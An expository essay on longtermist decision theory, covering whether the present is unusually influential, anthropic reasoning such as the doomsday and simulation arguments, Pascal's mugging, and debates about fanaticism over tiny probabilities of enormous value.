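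MacAskill doesn't conclude that we should save for ever. Learning will eventually slow down, and each generation that waits has less of the future left to influence.

Moral progress is a reason to save only if we expect our heirs' values to be better by our own standards. A Victorian who wanted the future to follow Victorian values had good reason not to leave money to us. MacAskill accepts this in his post and says that this argument for saving appeals more to people who think there are moral truths to discover. Someone set on maximising total value would also have to consider whether wiser heirs might give up that goal.

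Mogensen doubts that MacAskill has found a trend. MacAskill compares us with people in 1600, 1920 and 1970, and each time finds us more influential. He says little about whether people in 1920 were more influential than people in 1600. His comparisons are therefore as consistent with the present being a single exception as with a steady rise in influence.

Mogensen's main objection is that the line between spending and investing is unclear. Earlier generations shape later ones, so it is surprising that later people should have more influence. This makes sense only if much of what earlier people achieved through later people counts as investment. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment. Yet he also suggests that someone in 1600 might have had unusual direct influence by shaping lasting values, for instance through religious institutions. It is hard to see why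 recruiting altruists should count as investment while spreading good values counts as spending. If every action with a distant payoff is an investment, then all longtermist work is investment and there is no choice between spending and saving.

He also argues that a rising trend in the good direct spending can do is not necessarily a reason to save. If the good we could do by investing had always equalled the good we could do by spending, with both rising over time, we would have no reason to prefer either today.

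This case is possible only if savings suffer heavy losses. If a unit of resources did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 10 today, saving it until now would have done 10 times as much good, unless nine-tenths of it was likely to be lost in the meantime. Losses that large are plausible over four centuries of wars and revolutions. Mogensen's objection therefore makes the inductive argument depend on how well savings survive, which MacAskill doesn't address in his historical comparisons.

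### How MacAskill's view has changed

MacAskill has since become less sceptical that the present is unusually influential. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described two ways of forecasting. One is to assume that broad trends will continue and that our time is not special. The other is to examine the mechanism behind a change, such as the exponential spread of a virus. He had been comparing their records informally, and thought the second had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI. He now took seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive within three to five years, though he acknowledged that superforecasters mostly disagreed with him.

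He also had a more specific reason to think the following five to ten years were special. Investment in AI was rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years and force people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

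If this is right, the inductive argument is much weaker, even if knowledge keeps growing. People in 2100 may be far wiser than we are, but they will live too late to make those decisions. How many people alive today can affect them is a separate question.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney distinguish minimal from expansive longtermism partly by who has this kind of influence. On the minimal version, perhaps only a few key decision-makers have it, while on the expansive version nearly everyone does.

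The expansive version also requires there to be many ways of improving the far future besides preventing technological catastrophes. Greaves and Tarsney find saving and space settlement the most promising candidates. They are less convinced by faster economic growth, which may only bring humanity to the same limit sooner. They are very uncertain about trying to improve values and institutions, because huge numbers of people have been pushing those in competing directions for thousands of years.

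Most decisions don't offer a direct way to reduce existential risk. A transport minister can't give the transport budget to AI safety researchers, because higher authorities or the courts would stop it. Someone choosing between cereal and toast for breakfast has no option that would bring about a nuclear arms treaty.

A defender of the expansive version could reply that small choices have indirect effects. A nutritious breakfast might make someone more productive and so raise economic growth very slightly, and growth probably affects the long-run future. If the future is large enough, this effect could matter more than how the breakfast tastes. Greaves and Tarsney call such reasoning suggestive but inconclusive. If it is right, nearly everyone has some influence, but hardly anyone could use that influence without knowing whether faster growth makes the future better or worse.

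How much money should go to the far future depends on how quickly the best opportunities run out. Greaves and Tarsney work through an example in which the value of an extra dollar halves whenever total spending doubles. The world spends 0.001% of its GDP, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk. An extra dollar spent this way does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year.

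- Raising the spending tenfold, to 0.01% of GDP, would make the two dollars equally valuable.
- Providing everyone in the world with $500 a year would take about 4% of GDP.
- The best division therefore gives consumption 400 times as much as risk reduction, since 4% is 400 times 0.01%.
- Dividing the whole of GDP in that proportion leaves about 0.25% for risk reduction.

If an extra dollar spent on risk reduction initially did 10,000 times as much good as a dollar spent elsewhere, spending on risk reduction would have to reach 10% of GDP before the two were worth the same. The best division would then be 10 to 4 in favour of risk reduction, or about 71% of GDP.

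Greaves and Tarsney believe that some longtermists would put the starting advantage at ten or less and others at 10,000 or more. Even an advantage of ten would justify spending 250 times as much as the example assumes. But once spending reached 0.25% of GDP, another dollar spent on reducing risk would do no more good than a dollar of ordinary consumption, and a donor who started giving then would have no special influence over the far future.

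## How likely anyone is to be among the influential few

Suppose a trillion trillion people are yet to be born, and a few people alive today can decide how well those future lives go. Only one person in a million trillion can be among the million most influential. Being one of them would be a remarkable coincidence, and most of us would want strong evidence before believing it about ourselves. Some philosophers conclude that we probably lack such influence, or that the future is probably much shorter than it looks.

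### MacAskill's argument from priors

The argument uses a rule that Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption: reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers. Mogensen states it formally. Let N be the number of observers in the class and M the number who have some property F. Before considering any other evidence, you should set your probabilities so that

Pr(I have F | M/N = m/n) = m/n

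If you are one of 20 guests at a party and you know that the host secretly admires four of them, you should be 20% confident that you are one of the four.

MacAskill applies the rule to influentialness, the good a person can do per unit spent. He supposes that humanity settles 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, which gives about a trillion trillion future people. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is 10⁶/10²⁴, or one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the probability is still one in 100 million.

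A low prior does not settle the question. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe what we see when someone deals the cards. MacAskill replies that the claim to great influence is also "fishy". If the cards came out in perfect order, we would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. If we seem to live at the decisive moment, we should likewise suspect our reasoning, because people easily exaggerate the importance of their own time. He quotes Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who told his ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is awkward for his argument, since the Qin did unify China and imperial rule lasted, with interruptions, for about two thousand years.

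MacAskill measures how much evidence we would need with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Moving from a probability of one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians call 100 "decisive". He doubts that informal arguments about AI or engineered pandemics could give a factor in the millions.

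Some of the evidence is much stronger than that from a clinical trial, though, because we can be almost certain that we live very early in any long future. MacAskill accepts part of this, saying that anyone who thinks it 10% likely that the most influential time has unusually fast economic growth should be at least 10% confident that this time falls within the current 10,000 years. At ten billion people per century, a trillion people live in such a period. If the million most influential people are all among them, a random member of the trillion has a one-in-a-million chance of being one. The overall probability is then one in ten million, 100 billion times the original prior.

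Toby Ord proposed a different prior that gives earlier people better odds of being among the most influential. MacAskill replies that the reasons for expecting early people to be influential should be treated as evidence rather than built into the prior, and that Ord's prior implies that the most influential people were very likely in the past. He also points out that having more people come after you makes little difference by itself, since the first person ever born has only about twice as many successors as the median person.

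For a donor deciding whether to save, the relevant comparison is with people who could receive the money. If 100 billion people live in the next thousand years, the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is one in 100,000. MacAskill still finds it unlikely that anyone deciding today is in that group, but ordinary evidence could overcome a prior of that size.

### Mogensen's correction

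MacAskill's calculation assumes that the trillion trillion people will exist. Mogensen objects that Parfit thought our time was decisive partly because our survival is in doubt. If we knew that humanity would fill the galaxy, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. The claim should therefore be that the future is enormous in expectation.

It is tempting to put the expected number of people into MacAskill's calculation, but this gives the wrong answer. Let N be the number of people alive now or later, in millions. If we knew that N was n, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/n. Since we don't know N, we have to average over its possible values:

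Pr(among the top million) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

Suppose N is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. Then its expected value, E(N), is 505, and 1/E(N) is about 0.002. But E(1/N) is the average of 0.1 and 0.001, which is about 0.05, or about 25 times 1/E(N). The difference arises because small futures contribute most of E(1/N) but little of E(N).

In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, N is 7,700, so this possibility adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 10⁻⁵, to the prior. The prior is therefore at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion, whatever happens in the other 90% of cases.

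MacAskill could try to lower the probability again by including the 100 billion or so people who have already lived. Mogensen replies that donors can't pass money to the dead, and that MacAskill himself thinks past people had less influence than we do.

The correction makes great influence more credible, but almost entirely because humanity may be about to die out. Suppose the other 90% of the probability goes to a future of a trillion trillion people. If we then learned that we were among the million most influential, the self-sampling assumption would leave humanity with less than one chance in ten trillion of having that future, which would be bad news for a maximiser.

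### The doomsday argument

The same reasoning appears in the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) sets it out with two hypotheses. You start 5% confident that 100 billion people will ever live and 95% confident that 100 trillion will. You then learn that you are roughly the 60 billionth person to be born. A random person is a thousand times more likely to have that birth rank if the total is 100 billion. Your odds in favour of the larger total therefore fall from 19:1 to 0.019:1, and you should now be about 98% confident in the smaller one.

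Mogensen then replaces birth rank with importance, meaning the largest expected difference a person could make to the value of history. Suppose ten billion people live through the time of perils and are more important than everyone else. They make up 10% of all people if the total is 100 billion, but 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Finding that you are one of them therefore has the same effect on your confidence in each total as learning your birth rank.

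One popular reply adds a second rule, the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. This multiplies the odds of the hypothesis with the larger total by 1,000, which exactly cancels the doomsday argument and returns you to 95%.

The rule also undoes Mogensen's correction. If we weight each possible value of N by its size, the prior becomes

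Σ (1/n) × n × Pr(N = n) / E(N) = 1/E(N)

Mogensen rejected this formula, but it is correct for anyone who accepts both assumptions, as MacAskill does. Under those assumptions, the prior probability of being highly influential is again about one in a million trillion, but learning that we are influential no longer gives us reason to think extinction is more likely.

Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher is an objection to the self-indication assumption. Physicists have two theories left, one with a trillion trillion observers in the cosmos and one with a trillion times as many. A philosopher tells them to skip the cheap experiment that would decide between them because, under the assumption, the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. This seems absurd, but the alternatives may be no better. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone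 who holds a rival view must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions.

Mogensen thinks the self-indication assumption defeats the argument from birth rank but not the argument from importance. Before you learn anything about history, you know that you occupy a particular time and place, which exactly one person occupies whether the total number of people is larger or smaller. A random person is a thousand times more likely to be that person if the total is smaller, which cancels the boost that the self-indication assumption gives to the larger total. Learning your birth rank gives you no further evidence, because you already know that you come before anyone who exists only if the total is larger. But you can't infer from your location that you are important, so Mogensen treats your importance as new evidence of doom.

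This seems to count the same evidence twice. Once you know that you are among the 100 billion people who exist under both hypotheses, your chance of being one of the ten billion important people is 10% under each. Learning that you are important then gives you no reason to favour either hypothesis. If this is double counting, the self-indication assumption is a reply to both arguments.

People who reject that assumption can instead conclude that they have almost no power over the long-run future, in which case their position in history is not unusual. Mogensen leans towards this response, and suggests that we may be as helpless as a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid come down.

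Another reply is that the reference class may not include our descendants. Bostrom suggests that their minds and concerns might differ so much from ours that we shouldn't reason as if we could have been one of them. The doomsday argument would then predict only that people like us will cease to exist, which might happen because they turned into something else. Mogensen is unpersuaded, since any reasoning from frequencies requires choosing a reference class.

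The doomsday argument does not make the far future negligible. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering considers two futures that seem equally likely at first, one a thousand times as large as the other. The doomsday argument makes the larger future a thousand times less likely, but a thousand times as much is at stake in it, so the two effects cancel. The essay then supposes that we have only a 1% chance of reliably affecting the far future, which makes helping people now about a hundred times better.

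The penalty shrinks if there are many civilisations and we don't know what fraction of them last. Long-lived civilisations contain far more observers, so we were more likely to find ourselves in one to begin with. If every fraction is equally likely, the odds against us having the larger future are about 6 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. With the same 1% chance of affecting it, working on the far future would be about 1.4 times as good as helping people now.

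### Pascal's mugging and the leverage penalty

Another argument against expecting anyone to have great influence comes from a puzzle about very large numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, posed it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it. The stranger's number, with one more arrow, is vastly larger still.

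The stranger is almost certainly lying. But one standard method bases a hypothesis's probability only on the length of its shortest description, and a few arrows can describe an enormous number. The number of victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks, so someone who maximises expected value would hand over the money. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's milder version, in which Pascal gives up his wallet for a promised 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. If Pascal thinks the offer has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being honest, his expected gain is a thousand days.

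Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, describes a popular answer from the economist Robin Hanson. If N people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's fate. The probability that any one person can decide what happens to all N should therefore fall in proportion to N, to roughly k/N for some constant k. The expected number of people saved by paying the stranger is then

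N × k/N = k

This is the same whether the stranger threatens a million people or 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky called the reduction a leverage penalty. The penalty lowers the probability itself, unlike rules for ignoring small probabilities.

Yudkowsky also raised a serious objection. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (a one followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), then tears a burning hole in the sky to prove his powers. The prior probability that you can save so many people is about one in a googolplex, and no evidence that fits in a human brain could overcome it, so you would have to keep believing that he would not save them. You would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex, merely because it would make people today too important.

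You might pay him anyway. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when he is honest than when he is lying, the probability that he is honest rises to a billion times k/N, and the expected number of lives saved rises to a billion times k. You would hand over the five dollars while almost certain that it would achieve nothing. Yudkowsky found this suspicious but had no better rule to offer.

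The objection has much less force for futures of the size that longtermists discuss. Yudkowsky imagines a universe that could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, with its fate depending on the 10¹¹ people who have ever lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of those people is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Any particular sequence of 230 coin tosses is about as improbable, yet we can come to believe in one by watching the coin. If only people on early Earth have experiences like ours, looking around a room is enough to show that we are among them. On this view, MacAskill's demand for a Bayes factor of 10 million seems modest, at least for the part of the improbability that comes from living so early.

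### If most people like us live in simulations

Looking around a room would be much weaker evidence of being on early Earth if many beings had the same experiences without being there. Bostrom's simulation argument is a reason to take this possibility seriously. If advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, most minds that seem to live in the twenty-first century may be inside computers. The philosopher Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has defended a probability on the order of 20% that we live in a simulation.

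Tomasik uses this idea to compare helping the far future with helping people and animals now. He measures experience in units equal to one year of a typical human life. With single letters in place of his subscripts, the quantities are:

- **E**, the experience on Earth in the next century or two, and **h**, the human share of it;
- **N**, the experience that an average civilisation will eventually create on its computers;
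- **c**, the fraction of civilisations that began as humans on Earth;
- **s**, the fraction of computed experience that belongs to simulated humans who think they live on Earth before space settlement, in simulations that include most of the planet's inhabitants.

If you are a random member of everyone who seems to be a human on early Earth, the probability that you are a biological human and not a simulated one is

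P = cEh / (Ns + cEh)

In Tomasik's example, a quarter of civilisations are human, N is 6.5 times E, and s is 3/26 of h. Then cEh is 0.25Eh and Ns is 0.75Eh, so P is 1/4. There is one real Earth for every three simulated ones.

He assumes that most simulations end too soon to have a far future of their own. Trying to improve the far future therefore achieves something only if you are on a real Earth, while helping others now works in either case. Let D be a discount for the difficulty of influencing distant events, and T the greater value of affecting a year of future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control. The value of far-future work (L) relative to short-term work (S) is

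L/S = P × N × T × D / E

When simulated humans greatly outnumber real ones, P is approximately cEh/(Ns). Substituting this gives

L/S ≈ T × D × ch/s

N cancels out because doubling the size of the future doubles what a real human can affect, but also doubles the number of simulated humans and so halves the chance of being a real one.

Tomasik then assumes that civilisations simulate one another in proportion to how common each kind is. The full formula becomes

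L/S = T × D / (E/N + F)

where F is the fraction of all computed experience that goes into simulating planets shortly before they settle space. Suppose F is one in a million. Raising N from a billion times E to 10³⁰ times E would then increase the ratio by only about 0.1%.

Tomasik offers rough guesses for the remaining quantities:

- **D = 10⁻³.** We are less sure whether our efforts will help or harm the far future, and later generations may undo them.
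- **T = 10⁴.** Perhaps 0.01% of future experience will be 100 million times as intense as ours.
- **F = 10⁻⁶.** About one part in 10,000 of computed experience goes into simulating ancestors, and 1% of that covers the period just before space settlement.

On these figures, work on the far future is still 10 million times as valuable as short-term work. Without simulations, and with N at 10³⁰ times E, it would be 10³¹ times as valuable. Tomasik concludes that the far future probably still matters more, by several orders of magnitude, but that the question is open. If future experience were no more intense than ours and 1% of it went into simulations of worlds like ours, short-term work would be ten times better. But he thinks people who want to prevent extinction may need a smaller discount, because later changes in values are less likely to undo what they achieve.

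### Reasoning as one person or for all one's copies

Someone could reply that if there is a reasonable chance that we are on the real Earth, we should act as if we are, because our choices matter most there. Tomasik thinks this reply works only for someone who reasons as a single person. He prefers to think of himself as all his copies, meaning every physical system that makes the same decisions he does. If a million copies live in simulations, a decision to help others now does a million times as much good.

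The two ways of reasoning give the same ratio if we know how common simulations are, but they can differ greatly if we don't. Suppose short-term work on one Earth does 1 unit of good, and work on the far future does 10¹² units on a real Earth and none in a simulation. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that no simulations exist and a 50% chance that there are a million simulated Earths for every real one.

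| Expected good | No simulations | A million simulations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, far future | 10¹² | 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| One person, short term | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All copies, far future | 10¹² | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| All copies, short term | 1 | 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁵ |

Someone deciding as a single person should consider far-future work 500 billion times better, while someone deciding for all their copies should consider it only 2 million times better. The single person's figure also falls to 2 million if they accept the self-indication assumption, because it makes the possibility with a million simulated Earths about a million times more likely.

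Deciding for all your copies requires crediting your action with what the copies do. A causal decision theorist would object that your choice doesn't cause theirs, since they run on other computers, perhaps in other galaxies. It is also unclear who counts as a copy. Future historians probably won't know which books are on your shelf, so someone in a simulation of our century would probably see different ones and might make different choices.

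Tomasik considers several other objections:

- **Almost no civilisation settles space.** Simulations would then be rare, but the future would also be much smaller, so it would matter less anyway.
- **Most simulations last a long time.** Simulated people could then have far futures of their own to influence. Tomasik replies that short simulations are cheaper to run, and that a simulation can't contain more computing than the civilisation running it.
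- **The simulators have unlimited computing power.** They might then run whole histories of the universe from beginning to end and simply look up the parts that interest them. Tomasik thinks short simulations could still be far more common, but calls the possibility extremely speculative.
- **Many simulations are nearly empty.** Hanson imagines one that contains only the guests at a party, with new people appearing if someone wanders into the street. Efforts to help distant strangers would achieve nothing there, which is why Tomasik counts only simulations that include most of the people and animals on Earth.

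Simulated minds might also lack consciousness, in which case F would be zero and far-future work would regain its full advantage. But this doubt has a limited effect for someone who decides on behalf of all their copies. If there is only a 1% chance that simulations are as common as Tomasik supposes, the advantage of far-future work rises from 10 million to about a billion, still far below 10³¹.

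## Tiny chances of enormous value

Much of the case for the far future rests on multiplying a very small probability by a very large number of lives. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating ten trillion good lives. The gamble has an expected value of ten lives, so someone who ranks options by expected value takes it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing and the person they could have saved will die. They would still take it at odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰ if success would create more than 10¹⁰⁰ good lives.

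Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability ε above zero, and any value v, there is some finite value V large enough that an ε chance of V is better than v for certain. If we rank options by expected value, any V above v/ε is large enough. The total view puts no limit on V, because the world could always contain more good lives.

Many philosophers find this absurd and conclude that something must be wrong with expected value. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. That is clearly a mistake, but it doesn't follow that ignoring a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance is also a mistake.

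### Wilkinson's arguments

Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to give up some other principle that is harder to reject. He doesn't assume that expected value is the right way to rank options.

One such principle is that a big enough increase in the payoff can always make up for some slight cut in its probability. Someone who could save one life for certain might swap that for a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives, then cut the probability by another millionth of itself in return for a vastly larger payoff, and so on. After about 21 million swaps, the chance of success is less than one in a billion. If each swap is an improvement, and betterness is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson admits that someone could deny that every swap is an improvement.

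He therefore adds an argument about scale. Multiplying all the payoffs in two gambles by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. Suppose someone claims that no payoff at odds of one in a billion is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some payoff at those odds is better than saving *one* life for certain, then multiplying everything by 1,000 gives a payoff that is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, which contradicts the claim. If no payoff at those odds is better than saving one life for certain, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no payoff at the lower one is better than even a minute benefit at the higher one.

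Another argument concerns events that nobody can now affect. On the total view, the value of history includes the lives of ancient Egyptians, and we don't know how good those lives were. For any target total, a sure benefit of v makes the difference only if everything else falls short by v or less, while a gamble that pays off makes the difference if everything else falls short by anything up to V. If we are uncertain enough about everything else, a shortfall of v or less is very unlikely, and the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given target.

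One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every target and a better chance of reaching some. Few philosophers deny that a dominating option is better. So even people who reject fanaticism must sometimes prefer the long shot, depending on how uncertain they are about Egypt.

Wilkinson then imagines that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and that years of research could remove it. Whatever the research found, people who reject fanaticism would then judge the gamble no better than the sure benefit. Yet they have to judge it better until they do the research. He finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

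### Reckless, timid or intransitive

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) turn the series of swaps into a paradox. You are about to die, but you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ten-year ticket that works with a probability of 99.9%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

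Every theory of how to rank gambles must therefore have at least one of three features:

- **Recklessness.** It recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- **Timidity.** It sometimes allows us to turn down an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Intransitivity.** It can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

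Timidity is harder to accept when the payoffs are unlikely anyway. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can redesign it to save 10,000 if it switches on, but with a 1% chance of a fault that reduces this to 999. This is clearly an improvement. Each further redesign multiplies the main payoff by ten and saves one fewer life if the fault occurs. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and it saves nobody if the fault occurs. A timid theory might rank the original machine above this one, but that implies that at least one of the redesigns was not an improvement.

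Reckless theories also have implausible implications. A gamble can be better than every one of its possible outcomes, as in the St Petersburg gamble, and any chance of an infinite payoff tends to matter more than everything finite.

Someone who thinks recklessness is probably false may still have to act recklessly. Suppose you are unsure which moral theory is right and combine the utilities that rival theories assign to an outcome:

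u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The weights a₁ to aₙ are positive, so if even one theory sets no upper limit on utility, then u has no upper limit either, however small that theory's weight. Beckstead and Thomas note that we could take this as an objection to combining theories this way.

### Russell's reply

Beckstead and Thomas also make an argument about distant galaxies that resembles Wilkinson's about Egypt. Russell is persuaded by neither this argument nor the one about the Indus Valley, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism (*On two arguments for Fanaticism*, 2021).

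The galaxy argument relies on the idea that events we can't affect don't change which option is better. If only the number of happy lives matters, this idea contradicts stochastic dominance once we allow gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. The Indus Valley argument assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Russell proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson's premises therefore can't all be true.

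We can repair both arguments by weakening the principles. For example, we could say that distant events are irrelevant only when each gamble has finitely many possible outcomes. That version supports fanaticism, but it is hard to see why the number of outcomes should matter. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

His results do not affect the argument from swaps or the argument from scale. People who reject fanaticism still have to explain which of the devil's trades we should refuse.

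### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton suggest that we may ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Smith argues that people can't calculate probabilities exactly, so a rule that lets us ignore outcomes with zero probability must allow a margin of error, ε. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need a margin of error too, which would let us ignore any outcome with a probability below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually every outcome.

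Beckstead and Thomas point out that we can make almost any outcome improbable by describing it in enough detail. Ten more years of happy life might have a 50% chance, but each exact way of spending those years has a chance close to zero. They suggest a better rule, which ignores only the extremes. If the combined probability of the best outcomes is below the threshold, the rule uses them only to break ties, and it treats the worst outcomes the same way.

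This rule still gives odd results near the threshold. A chance of 10⁸⁰ lives just below it would be no better than a chance of one life just above it, even if the probabilities differed by only a few trillionths of a percent. The rule also permits gambles that seem almost as bad as those it excludes. If the threshold is 0.00001, then for any sure thing there is a payoff large enough that a 0.000011 chance of it is better.

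### An upper limit on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to set an upper limit on how much any outcome can count. One formula, adapted from an example of Russell's, is

U(n) = 1 − 2^(−n/K)

Here n is the number of good lives and K sets how quickly extra lives lose importance. The first K lives bring U to 0.5 and the next K bring it to 0.75, but U never reaches 1. If K is a trillion, the first life is worth about 7 × 10⁻¹³. No payoff is worth more than 1, so a gamble whose chance of paying off is below 7 × 10⁻¹³ can't be better than creating that one life for certain.

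On the total view, the trillionth good life adds as much value as the first. Someone who wants to maximise the total can therefore use this formula only to represent their attitude to risk, not to measure value.

Beckstead and Thomas give an example of how extreme this attitude is. One option gives you ten billion years of happy life if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The other gives you 10⁸⁰ years of happy life if it lands heads and an hour and one second of misery if it lands tails. If ten billion years is already close enough to the limit, you should choose the first option to avoid the extra second of misery.

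Bad outcomes are also a problem for the formula. If we count bad lives as negative values of n, U has no lower limit, so a tiny chance of a terrible enough future would be worse than any smaller disaster that was certain. We could add a lower limit as well, but then the ranking of two options could depend on how much value the rest of the universe already contained.

### Risk aversion

Risk aversion, as the philosopher Lara Buchak models it, doesn't avoid fanaticism unless value has an upper limit. Her theory allows people to give more weight to worse outcomes. It uses a function R that converts probabilities into weights, so that an ε chance of V, and otherwise nothing, is worth R(ε) × V. However small R(ε) is, a large enough V can make up for it, so a risk-averse person can still have reason to take a long shot.

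Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that it can also count against preserving humanity. He considers four futures, measuring value in years of extremely happy human life, and uses the function R(x) = xᵏ. The last column gives the weights when k is 1.5, which means valuing a 50% chance of 100 units as much as 35 units for certain.

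| Future | Value | Probability | Weight, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but it gets only about a fifth as much weight.

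Pettigrew then compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, which makes the other three futures more likely in proportion. This adds about a billion happy years in expectation. The Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by the same amount and is the better choice for anyone with a k above 1.5.

Pettigrew suggests that this might apply even to people who don't mind risk. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers knows that three of them would rather turn back than risk serious injury. He thinks she should turn back, because when we put others in danger we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He doesn't take a position on the conclusion, and expects many readers to reject the longtermist's account of value instead.

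The result is sensitive to the chance of a miserable future. Lowering that chance from one in 10 million to one in 30 million, with k still at 1.5, makes the Happy Future Fund the better choice again. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three. Pettigrew's case is therefore stronger evidence that risk aversion does not reliably support preserving humanity than that it favours extinction.

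### Requiring only stochastic dominance

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) suggests that rational choice might require only that we avoid stochastically dominated options. If we are uncertain enough about the rest of the universe, this rule agrees with expected value in most ordinary cases. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives then dominates saving one life for certain, for the reason that Wilkinson's Egyptian example illustrates. Without that uncertainty, the first option doesn't dominate the second, which makes the rule look too weak.

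The more uncertain we are, the smaller the probability can be. Wilkinson says the result holds if our uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails) whose width is at least the sure benefit divided by the gamble's probability of success. For a sure benefit of one life and a one-in-a-billion gamble, a width of a billion lives is enough. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that we are uncertain enough about the number of inhabited planets for the rule to favour many gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and probably many with much smaller chances.

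When the odds are too long for dominance to decide between the options, this theory permits either one. Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, since on this theory a fanatical gamble is no worse than the safe option. The theory would also leave many other pairs of options unranked. Tarsney later argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in full generality.

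We could also stop using formal theories in such cases. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that we can sometimes violate these theories without being irrational, and that they break when values are huge. This may be the most natural reaction to the devil's offer. But a donor choosing between bednets and existential risk still needs to know whether the values at stake are large enough to break the theory.

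### Whether the long-term case needs tiny chances

According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, a short guide to Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill reply to the charge of fanaticism partly by suggesting that perhaps we should be fanatical. They may not need that reply, because several different probabilities enter the argument and some of them are not tiny:

- **The chance that a catastrophe happens.** This is at least 0.1% for AI alone on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, and Ord's figure for all existential risks is far higher.
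- **The chance that a society prevents it.** For $1 billion of spending on AI safety, their figure is at least one in 100,000.
- **The chance that one donor makes the difference.** Greaves and MacAskill imagine a philanthropist named Shivani. If she gives $10,000, her chance is one in ten billion.
- **The chance that the future is enormous.** Their main estimate needs only a 0.1% credence in settlement of the Solar System, and their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives doesn't need even that.

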